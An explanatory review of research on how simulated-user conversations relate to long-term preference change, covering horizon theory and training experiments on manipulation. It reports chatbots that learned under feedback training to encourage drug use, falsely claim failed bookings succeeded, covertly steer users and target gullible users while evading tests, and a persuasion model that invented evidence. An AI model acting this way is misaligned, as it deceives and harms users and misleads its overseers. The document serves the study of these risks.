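# Can short simulated conversations represent long-term preference change?

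## Simulated conversations and the time over which preferences change

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Researchers use simulated users to test whether an AI system learns to change what people want or believe, and whether it does so more when its training rewards results further in the future (a longer "optimization horizon"). Most simulated conversations last between one and a few dozen exchanges, while people's preferences form and fade over weeks and months. It is an open question how well these conversations represent that slower change.

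A simulated user might be given instructions that describe an office worker who is content to keep her savings in a bank account. An assistant then argues for investing in shares. The simulated user's replies are doubtful at turn 3 and curious at turn 12, and at turn 20 it rates shares above the bank account. The run takes a few minutes, and the researcher then resets the simulated user for the next run.

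A real office worker with the same savings might talk to an assistant on most days for three months, with money coming up on perhaps fifteen of those days. In between, she sleeps, forgets most of the arguments, hears from a brother who once lost a lot on shares, moves a small sum into shares and watches it fall, and gets a raise. At the end she too prefers shares. Her first and last answers match the simulated user's, but it is unclear whether the assistant contributed to her change at all.

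### What simulated users are for

Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe user simulation as building an agent that mimics what a particular user would do when attempting a particular task with a particular system. The agent can be as simple as older simulators, which predicted a single click or star rating from hand-written rules or logs of past behavior. Language models can write any reply, and a researcher can create a new kind of user by writing a one-paragraph description, called a "persona".

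Much of the case for simulated users comes from the drawbacks of the alternatives. Laboratory studies with people are slow and expensive, and participants tire or learn the task, so a repeat of the experiment is never quite a repeat. Logs from a live product cover only the version that was running at the time. A live trial of two versions exposes real customers to whichever is worse. With simulated users, a researcher can change one thing about the assistant and run the same cast again at little cost. (The control is less complete than it looks: *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that two simulated users with identical personas can drift into different people under different experimental conditions.)

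Ethics matters more here than in most uses of simulation because the effect being studied may be harmful. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) lists as a benefit that developers can test rare or risky scenarios without exposing people to them. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counselors, simulates vulnerable clients because experiments with real ones could cause psychological damage. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were asking about drug use or theft. They write that doing the same with real people would be very costly and might raise ethical problems.

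Their experiment addresses whether a system trained on users' approval learns to earn it by manipulating them, the question that brings most researchers in this area to simulated users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the worry with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her health concerns satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The training therefore favors soothing, and Alice ends up content with a diet she had asked for help to avoid. Before today's chatbots, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) raised the same worry about the software that picks posts and videos for people, and proposed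 estimating preference shifts before deploying a system.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes propensity, meaning how often a system uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs or behavior change compared with a baseline. Simulated users are better suited to measuring propensity, because the researcher is counting the AI system's own behavior. Efficacy depends on how people react, and a simulated user replaces those reactions with a program's. When a system is trained on simulated reactions, the two measures become linked, because the system learns to use whatever works on the simulator.

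### Turns, sessions and calendar time

There are three ways to say how long an interaction lasted. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation, with hours or days of ordinary life before the next. Calendar time is the number of real days, weeks or months that pass. Researchers also speak of an episode, the whole stretch of simulated interaction before they reset the simulated user, and an episode can hold one session or many. With invented but ordinary numbers, the office worker and her simulated counterpart compare like this:

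| | Turns | Sessions | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated episode | 20 | 1 | minutes |
| The same episode, made longer | 520 | 1 | hours at most |
| A person, eight turns a day, five days a week | 520 | 65 | 13 weeks |

Papers differ in where they draw these lines. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) represents a user's history as a series of sessions, C = {S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ}, and each session as a series of message pairs that form a complete stretch of dialogue on one topic. The notation doesn't record the time between sessions, so S₁ and S₂ could be a minute or a month apart.

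Other researchers represent the passage of time by putting dates on generated text, without waiting for that time to pass. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep track of a user, generates histories that cover a simulated week, month or quarter, with an average of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per persona and about 16 turns in each session. The simulated quarter therefore contains about 31,000 turns, at a rate of about 22 sessions a day. *CAPTURE* (2026), another test built on synthetic users, draws the gaps between events at random, with a median of eight hours, a minimum of five minutes and a maximum of fourteen days. Simulated time may be enough for testing whether an assistant notices that a preference is out of date, but it is less clear whether it is enough for studying how a person comes to hold that preference.

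Lengthening a simulated conversation mostly adds more of the same. Turn 300 follows turn 299 within seconds, and in the simplest designs the model still has every earlier message in its input, word for word. A person talking with an assistant for the fortieth evening remembers a phrase or two from the earlier conversations and perhaps a mood, and some of that memory is wrong. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, point out that language models may know about patience as a concept but lack the training data to model how it works in people, and may also fail to simulate the limits of working memory and shifts in attention.

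Adding turns also doesn't bring other people into the simulation. The real office worker can talk to her brother, but the user in a two-party simulation hears only from the assistant, even after 500 more turns.

A person who quits a job on an assistant's recommendation learns over months whether it was a good idea, whereas the simulator writes the outcome for a simulated user. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, the simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides, experiences an outcome and continues to rate the assistant. The researchers made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly, a set-up they call unrealistic. They also observe that real users may approve of a reply whose bad effects appear only much later. A user's judgment after ten weeks can be the opposite of their judgment after ten minutes, and adding more turns to a ten-minute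 conversation will not reveal this.

We can't predict whether a short simulated conversation will overstate or understate the long-term effect. Forgetting and the brother's influence may weaken the effect over time, while repetition, habit and growing trust may strengthen it.

### Terms for change

A preference ranks one thing above another, as when someone would rather have tea than coffee at breakfast. A belief takes something to be true, for instance that the bakery shuts at six. A change in belief can change a preference. Someone who learns that the bakery now shuts at five will prefer to go earlier, without having acquired any new taste, and will go back to the old habit if the information proves false. Other preference changes don't depend on a belief in this way, so correcting one would not reverse them.

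Preferences also change without an AI system's influence. *HorizonBench* (2026) summarizes psychological research as finding that people construct their preferences partly in context, and that those preferences shift with experience, roles and life events. If a new father comes to like quiet weekends, the change is natural, meaning it would have happened without the AI system. If he takes up running only because an assistant kept suggesting it, the change is induced.

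Carroll and colleagues make the distinction exact by imagining a system that does nothing at every step. The natural course is how a person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects how the person judges things) would develop alongside that inactive system. A system influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the possible courses differ from what they would be with the inactive system. In a simulation, a researcher can run the inactive version too. Research on people needs a comparison group because nobody can live the same three months twice. The comparison is easier in a simulation partly because twenty turns with no dates and no life events leave hardly any natural change to subtract.

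Four more terms describe what happens to an induced change afterwards. Suppose a family cuts back from six meat dinners a week to two after watching a documentary, and a month later is eating four. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable. Here it is one half, because the immediate effect was a reduction of four dinners and the reduction is now two. Decay is the shrinking of the effect once exposure has stopped, which in this case is the rise from two meat dinners to four.

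Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated, as when a new refrigerator's hum keeps someone awake on the first night but goes unnoticed by the tenth. In the standard description, which *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* cites, the response falls until it levels off. Elapsed time matters as well as the number of repetitions. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* sets out to explain several characteristics, including that the response recovers at least partly when the stimulus stays away, and that some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks. Giving someone twenty compliments in ten minutes is therefore a different treatment from giving one each evening for twenty evenings.

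Accumulation is the build-up of an effect over sessions, as each session adds to what remains from earlier ones. Its size depends heavily on retention. Suppose a weekly conversation raises someone's rating of a product by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a share r of the total shift survives until the following week. Right after the thirteenth conversation, the total shift is 10 × (1 − r¹³) / (1 − r), which is just under 17 points if r is 0.4 and about 75 if r is 0.9. Habituation would lower both figures because later conversations would add less than 10 points. Right after the first conversation, the shift is 10 points in both cases, so a one-session episode cannot be used to tell them apart.

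### A changed preference and a changed answer

The simulated office worker gave a new answer at turn 20, but answers can change for many reasons. People may agree out of politeness or to end a conversation, and they may turn down breakfast because they have just eaten. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the breakfast case should count as a change of preference, but they note that current methods for learning preferences from behavior would tend to record it as one.

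*CAPTURE* had to deal with the same problem in a study of forty people, who each took part in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. At the end of every session, participants labelled each preference attributed to them as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. A transcript alone often does not show which label is right, because someone who says "I'd like something light tonight" may be on a diet or may have eaten a large lunch.

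A sincere statement may also differ from what a person believes over time. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses people who sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. Schwitzgebel proposes separating the judgment someone makes in the moment from belief as a standing disposition. On this view, a belief shows itself over many occasions, and a sincere reply is only one of them. Much the same holds for preferences. If the real office worker has come to prefer shares, she should still show that preference next week, in answer to a differently worded question, with the assistant switched off, and in what she does with her money.

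A researcher can partly test whether a simulated user's preference has changed by rewording the question or offering a choice that involves a trade-off, and these checks are useful. It is harder to test whether the change would last until the following week. When the simulated user is a fixed model with a persona, any new disposition exists only in the transcript that produced it, and a reset removes both.

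### What a short episode could show

Which features of long-term change could a short simulated conversation reproduce, which must its designers assume, and which does it leave out?

A short simulated conversation could in principle reproduce a user's immediate reaction to a flattering or one-sided reply, and the way an assistant adjusts when the user objects. It could also show how a system learns, during training, to use a tactic that is rewarded before the conversation ends. This is true only if the simulated reactions resemble human ones, so researchers have to compare them with the reactions of real people.

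A researcher using a short simulated episode must assume values for retention, the rate at which a repeated tactic wears out, the pace of natural change, and whether advice turns out well. The simulator's long-run result then depends on those values, as it did with the 0.4 and the 0.9 above. The episode also leaves out anything nobody thought to include, such as the brother and the raise.

Balog and Zhai reasonably argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They compare it with search-engine testing, where relevance judgments are nearly always incomplete but the better engine still tends to score higher. By the same reasoning, a simulated user who is wrong about the size of an effect might still show which of two assistants is more manipulative. This argument works if the assistants' ranking stays the same over time, but it may not. Suppose one assistant shifts a preference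 by 10 points and a tenth of that shift remains after three months, while another shifts it by 4 points and three quarters remains. The first has a lasting effect of 1 point and the second 3 points, but a twenty-turn test would have ranked the second as safer.

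## What the theory says about horizon, persistence and the incentive to influence

Whether an AI system gains by changing a person's preferences depends on how long it keeps collecting reward afterwards and how long the change lasts. People who build simulations set both by deciding when an episode ends and how quickly, if at all, the simulated user's preferences revert. The theory shows how the incentive varies with these choices, but not which values are right.

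### A decision process in which the person changes

Much of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the system takes an action and collects a reward, and the odds of each possible next state depend only on the present state and the action. The rule that sets the rewards stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let that rule change along with the person whose judgment it stands for. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

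- S, the possible states of the outside world (a single one is s)
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person (a single one is θ)
- A, the actions open to the AI system (a single one is a)
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition rule, which gives the probability of moving to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after the system takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would assign to that step while in cognitive state θ

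Because the transition rule includes θ, an action today can change the θ used to rate later actions. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing at every step. The natural course introduced earlier is the distribution P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop), and a policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. There is an incentive to influence if every policy that scores best influences the person.

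This definition includes side effects. If a system maximized only the randomness of its own behavior, and this happened to shift people's tastes, Carroll and colleagues would still call that an incentive to influence. Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a narrower idea. They call part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to specify what we want for it and influencing it can easily go wrong, as with a person's political beliefs. They try to remove any incentive to control that part. Side effects can remain under their approach, so it is safe only if unplanned influence does little harm. The broader definition suits simulation better because a researcher can apply it without working out what the system was aiming at.

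"Doing nothing" is harder to define for a real product. Studies of whether social media algorithms amplify certain posts have used several baselines, including a reverse chronological feed, a random feed and no platform at all. Silence is an odd baseline for an assistant that someone has opened to ask a question, and a blander assistant might be a better one. How much influence a study finds depends partly on the choice of baseline.

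### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The simplest example in the paper has one person, Bob, with two cognitive states. In his natural state, Bob gives a reward of 10 when the system leaves him alone and −100 when it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives 100 for being shown more and −100 for being left alone. If the system leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his natural state.

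Suppose the system maximizes "real-time reward", which means that it adds up Bob's ratings and takes each one from Bob as he is at that step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this, because each click comes from the user of that moment. The totals are:

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence him at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

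Influence loses at one step and at two, and wins from three steps onward. A two-step simulation would give this system a clean record.

The threshold also depends on when Bob rates the interaction. If he rates all of it at the end, from his final point of view, influencing him is already the best choice at a horizon of one step. If only his original preferences count, the system should leave him alone at any horizon. Two simulated experiments of equal length can therefore create different incentives if one collects a rating after every turn and the other collects only one at the end.

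The model can show that a system has a reason to change someone, but a person has to judge whether the change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematics, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a woman called Diana to get off the couch. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has energy. Many readers will object to what happens to Bob but not to what happens to Diana.

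### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) favored short-sighted systems to avoid incentives to influence people. Farquhar and colleagues, and separately Everitt and colleagues, gave examples in which even a one-step horizon creates such an incentive. In a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender system, Chen suggested that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

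The horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If it takes ten steps to persuade someone of a view, a system with a horizon of five steps cannot carry out the plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan is rewarded. A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and leaves the quick ones available.

The horizon also determines whether influence is worthwhile. Changing someone takes time that could be spent pleasing them as they are, so the later gain has to exceed the reward lost in the meantime, as it does for Bob at step three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. It covers finite models with two cognitive states in which every transition is certain, one particular action moves the person from the original state to the altered one, and the person can never go back. Suppose that, averaged over an endless run, some policy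 earns more per step from the altered person than any policy can earn from the unaltered one. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person. The proof works because reaching the altered state loses a fixed amount of reward, while the extra reward arrives at every later step, so the loss becomes negligible over a long enough run.

Finally, a shorter horizon can be more harmful than a longer one because it leaves out later effects. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while one that looks further ahead keeps to ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

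Today's chatbots may have the same problem. Developers commonly train them on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that such single-session judgments favor agreement and validation, even when these leave the person worse off later. If the harm of flattery takes weeks to appear, the training data won't capture it, and neither will a simulation that collects the same kind of judgment.

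These effects can combine so that an incentive appears and then disappears as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and worse at all others. A researcher who tested episodes of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive and might wrongly assume that there was none in between. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which the incentive alternates forever, with influence optimal only at odd horizons.

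Real systems can also influence people in several ways at once, each with its own thresholds. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might give its system time to learn that forming a habit in the user yields even more reward. This is the paper's hypothetical example, and it is an open question whether deployed recommenders find such strategies.

### Episode length, planning depth and retraining

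"Horizon" can mean the length of an episode or how far ahead the system plans at each step of a longer interaction. In the clickbait example, a system that plans for an episode of known length should serve news at every step except the last, then switch to clickbait because there is no later reward to lose. Resetting a simulated user after twenty turns creates the same kind of last step. If a system behaves well until turn 19 and manipulates the user at turn 20, the reset may be the reason, and a product that people return to every day has no such final turn.

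A system can also fail to act on an incentive that exists, which Krueger and colleagues call a "hidden" incentive. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so zero is the best prediction for both if the program doesn't try to influence them. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time, and so easier to predict. An ordinary learner did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best-performing fifth. Many of the resulting learners did exploit it, although the measure of performance had not changed.

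Their remedy, "context swapping", resembles resetting a simulated user. It rotates several learners through separate copies of an environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from having changed it. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a content recommender. Frequent resets might suppress manipulation in the same way, by moving the system to a new user before it can benefit from a lasting change in the previous one. The result would then be weak evidence about a deployed assistant, which keeps the same users for months.

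A company may also call a system short-sighted when it isn't. YouTube's 2016 recommender chose one video at a time, but it did so by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, so each choice already took later viewing into account. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on data from its own latest version, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They add that shifting conditions and extra filtering may weaken this effect in practice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the similar point that when engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust systems on short-term measures, the versions that survive may be those that bring in the most profit over the long run. A simulation of one training run leaves out this repeated retraining and selection.

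### How decay changes the incentive

Theorem 1 requires that the person can never go back. An invented example shows what happens without that condition. Influencing a user lowers the system's reward by 5 once, and the effect then raises it by 1 per step while it lasts. If a share r of the effect survives each step, the net gain over H steps is (1 − r^H) / (1 − r) − 5. With no decay, the net gain is H − 5.

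| Steps before the reset | No decay | 90% survives each step | 80% survives each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| 10 | +5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 | +45 | +4.9 | just under 0 |

Over ten steps, the same act of influence produces a clear net gain if its effect doesn't decay, but a net loss if 80% of the effect survives each step. Extending the episode doesn't help in the 80% case, because the gains add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which approaches but never reaches 5. With 90% survival, influence first produces a net gain at the seventh step. If a researcher resets the user after three steps, influence produces a net loss in every column, including the one with no decay.

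Simulating a user who never forgets therefore overstates the incentive to influence, while resetting the simulation early understates it. A short episode with such a user has both errors, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

An incentive to influence someone can survive decay, because the system may be able to renew the effect. Bob loses his taste for conspiracy theories after a single step without them, which is the fastest decay that model allows. Influencing him is still worthwhile for the system, since each renewal yields a reward of 100. An assistant that someone consults every day has many chances to renew a fading effect, and its incentive to do so depends on what it must give up each time.

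Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, simulated a user whose overall impression of a recommender decays at an explicit rate. At each step, the recommender offers either "Chocolate", which is engaging now but reduces engagement in the long run, or "Kale", which does the opposite. The impression is a number p, which becomes βp + 1 after Kale and βp − 1 after Chocolate, where β is the fraction of p that carries over from one step to the next. The impression can never move further from zero than 1 / (1 − β), which is 2 if β is 0.5 and 100 if β is 0.99. An S-shaped curve converts p into satisfaction, and a more satisfied user engages more with whatever the recommender offers.

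In this model, time passes only when the recommender makes a recommendation. A user who goes away for a month comes back with the same p, so β describes forgetting per exposure, not per day. To represent months of preference change, such a simulator needs an added rule for what happens to p between recommendations.

Mladenov and colleagues also show why a learner with a long horizon may still fail to detect the long-term effects of its recommendations. They cite evidence that some user states change over months, and estimate that a recommender's effect on them can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The lasting effect of any single recommendation is tiny compared with the differences in immediate reward. When they added noise to the satisfaction level and trained a learner ten times, its estimates of the value of Chocolate and Kale were nearly indistinguishable at all but the highest satisfaction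 levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. Their solution was to make the recommender repeat an action for several steps so that its effects could add up. A long-horizon experiment that finds no manipulation may therefore have used a learner that couldn't detect the reward for it.

### Three users with the same first session

The same arithmetic can describe how a person's preferences change. In this second illustration, also with invented numbers, Ines, Tom and Ruth each talk with an assistant once a week for twelve weeks. The assistant argues for a product, and each of them rates the product 10 points higher after the first session.

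Ines keeps 50% of her total shift from one session to the next, and Tom keeps 90%. By the earlier formula for weekly conversations, their totals after session n are 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r is 0.5 for Ines and 0.9 for Tom. Ruth also keeps 90%, but she habituates, so each new push is 70% as large as the last. Her total after session n is 10 × (0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ) / (0.9 − 0.7).

| | Ines | Tom | Ruth |
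|---|---|---|---|
| After session 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After session 2 | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| After session 5 | 19 | 41 | 21 |
| After session 12 | 20 | 72 | 13 |
| Four weeks after session 12, with no further contact | 1 | 47 | 9 |

Ruth's total peaks near 21 at session five and then falls, because the pushes are by then too small to replace what she loses each week. Tom's total is still rising at session twelve.

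As before, these people look the same in the data from session one, and simulating a thousand copies of each would only measure the same 10 points more precisely. Even after session two, Ines and Ruth differ by a single point, which is easy to miss with an ordinary rating scale. They differ more after the conversations stop. Ines has shifted more by session twelve, but she loses nearly all of that shift within a month, while Ruth keeps about two thirds of hers.

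The real values have to come from studies of people. Follow-up studies after a single conversation can measure retention, and trials of repeated conversations can measure habituation. Repetition may not weaken a response. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, draw on research into the "mere-exposure" effect, people's tendency to like things more as they meet them more often. In research on advertisements and audiovisual content, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

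It is also unknown whether pushes regain their strength over time. Ruth's shrink and never recover. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) instead represents satiation as a level that jumps with each exposure and keeps changing between exposures. If Ruth recovered during the week between sessions, her results would look more like Tom's. A simulator that counts only turns would leave out that recovery.

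### What these models leave out

Carroll and colleagues use only a few cognitive states in their examples, and one action can often move someone between them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize the framework for treating preferences as a single layer. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A man who starts running because an assistant suggested it has a new goal, but it may take him a year to think of himself as a runner. By then he might keep running without the assistant.

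A single retention rate would probably not describe changes in both wants and identity, since a want may be gone by the evening while an identity can persist for years. A short conversation is much more likely to change a want than an identity, so a researcher who measured how quickly that change decayed and applied the rate to all changes would underestimate how long deeper ones last. A researcher could also overestimate persistence by treating a simulated user's announcement of a new identity at turn 15 as evidence of a lasting change.

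Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that people's own actions change their preferences. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with, and earlier investments make them persist with a failing plan. The change can then continue after the AI system stops pushing, whereas in the examples above the effect only shrinks. Kanwal and Tran propose tracking the interface's design and tracking beliefs separately from preferences, but they leave the equations general and give no rates of change.

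Both of the main models treat relapse in extreme ways. Theorem 1 rules it out, and Bob relapses completely after a single quiet step. People who give up a habit often go back to it for a while and then try again, perhaps because of a bad week or an old friend. The general framework could represent this with a transition rule that includes chance, but the probabilities would be hard to find.

The worked examples also leave out other people and events, although the framework allows a modeler to include them. *HorizonBench*, which simulates long conversation histories for testing assistants, does include events. A life event can change some of the simulated user's preferences, but they stay fixed between events, so there is no gradual decay. The Chocolate and Kale user has gradual decay but no outside influences. Each simulator is reasonable for its own purpose, but neither could show whether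 an assistant's influence would last if, for example, the user's skeptical brother argued against it.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the transition rule is known, but acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn it from data. They sketch a way to do this by pooling records from many people, assuming that two people in the same cognitive state will change in the same way. The records would have to cover the changes of interest. Twenty-turn conversations could help estimate how people respond to the next message, but they contain no examples of which preferences a person keeps, loses or takes up again over the following three months.

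## Experiments that train or test AI on simulated users

Researchers have trained and tested AI systems on simulated interactions that last from one exchange to a hundred rounds. Some of the longest simulations fix the user's preferences at the start, so more rounds don't necessarily allow more preference change.

### Training on one or two turns

The main experiment with language models is by Williams and colleagues, who trained chatbots in four settings in 2024. A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, asks an assistant to book a flight or a hotel, wonders aloud whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asks a political question that reveals the user's own view. The therapy and political conversations have one turn, and the other two have two. A language model wrote roughly 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

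Another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini replaced it in the harmful-choice setting, where the smaller model wasn't realistic enough. In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the researchers trained it to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They then repeated the process with the new version. The two groups stand in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from real users.

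The safety-trained chatbot showed almost no harmful behavior at first, apart from some in the harmful-choice setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the downsides of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

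In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

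One turn was enough for this targeting because each conversation opened with a background note on the user, which typically described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the model could also use other cues. A deployed assistant without such a note would have to infer them from the conversation or from earlier sessions.

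The result assumes that ratings are final, since the simulated users cannot revise one a month later. Williams and colleagues give four reasons why real feedback might reward harm: such short-sightedness, users' desire for validation, their ignorance of chatbot actions they cannot see, and deliberate sabotage by users.

Williams and colleagues call the behavior they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because the older term, "tampering", better suits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. The chatbot learned to exploit preferences that its users already had. In the therapy setting, the user never replies, so there is no later point at which a changed preference could show.

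They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and they found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They blame the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Because the method failed at ten steps, the result is poor evidence about whether a ten-step incentive exists, as with the learner that couldn't tell Chocolate from Kale.

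### Preference drift by a chosen rule

Simulations of recommender systems had already run for much longer and let users' tastes change. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) offers free software for building them. One example simulates 1,000 users and 10,000 items over 100 time steps. Simulations of this kind represent each user's tastes and each item as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. After a user chooses an item, T-RECS can rotate the user's arrow toward the item's arrow.

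The size of that rotation determines the long-run result. Suppose a user's arrow starts 60 degrees away from one kind of video, and the user picks that kind at every step. If each choice closes 1% of the remaining gap, the gap after 100 steps is 22 degrees. If each choice closes 10%, the gap is almost zero by then. If the arrow also swings a tenth of the way back toward its starting point at each step, it settles halfway, at 30 degrees. These three predictions about whether recommendations transform people's tastes differ only because the researcher chose a different rule for each.

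Williams and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on induced preference shifts as evidence that recommenders trained on user feedback acquire an incentive to influence people. That work also used simulated users, and the researchers specified how the users' preferences changed. Its results show what a recommender would do if people's preferences changed in that way.

Lucherini and colleagues defend such models by arguing that they can produce results nobody wrote into the assumptions, much as a traffic jam can move backward while every car in it moves forward. This is a good argument for effects that arise between many users, such as the formation of clusters with similar tastes. It is weaker for change in a single user, because the model assumes how far each click moves that user. They also note that simulation studies of echo chambers have reached conflicting conclusions. Of 15 simulation studies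 they surveyed, 12 used custom software, and those on filter bubbles each defined the term differently. Shared software makes it easier to find out which assumption causes a disagreement, but checking whether that assumption is right requires data on people.

Simulated conversations can also follow a rule that researchers choose. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises a belief over 100 rounds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The chatbot is sycophantic at a rate the researchers set. They ran 10,000 conversations at each rate and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened more often with a more sycophantic chatbot, even though the user reasoned perfectly from the evidence as they understood it. But an ideal Bayesian never forgets,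 so the user's belief at round 100 reflects every earlier round.

### Longer conversations and repeated sessions

Most of the newer safety tests use between ten and twenty turns. In Spiral-Bench, created by Sam Paech, an AI system has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with Kimi-K2, another language model. Kimi-K2 plays an open-minded "seeker" who trusts quickly and is easy to influence, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight language models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns, in which a user's delusion progresses, and found that all eight tended to go along with it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user pursues set objectives at particular turns but adapts the wording to the AI's replies.

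In all three tests, the designers set much of the simulated user's course in advance. This makes the AI systems easier to compare, because they all face similar provocations. It also makes the user's condition at the last turn a poor measure of the assistant's effect, since a seeker instructed to be easily led will probably end up believing strange things with many different assistants. *Position* mentions a press account of a real user whose late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story, and whose sleep and eating deteriorated over days. A twenty-turn simulation can show an assistant feeding such a story, but it doesn't cover the days over which a person's sleep and eating could deteriorate.

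Adding turns can make the simulation less realistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were highly sycophantic toward the assistant from their first response and grew more so, while real users' sycophancy rose only slowly.

Among recent training experiments, the one in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying belief change. It uses records of trials at London's Central Criminal Court between 1674 and 1913. The AI system plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a simulated juror, who reports a probability of voting to convict after each turn. The reward is almost entirely the difference between the juror's last probability and the first.

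Against a stubborn juror, who starts at 10%, the smaller of Wei and colleagues' two main models initially raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability by 86 points and invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. The trained models also invented more in a house sale and a nutrition consultation, settings they had not trained on. When the researchers subtracted reward for each forbidden tactic, the models used far fewer of these tactics but also gained much less in persuasiveness.

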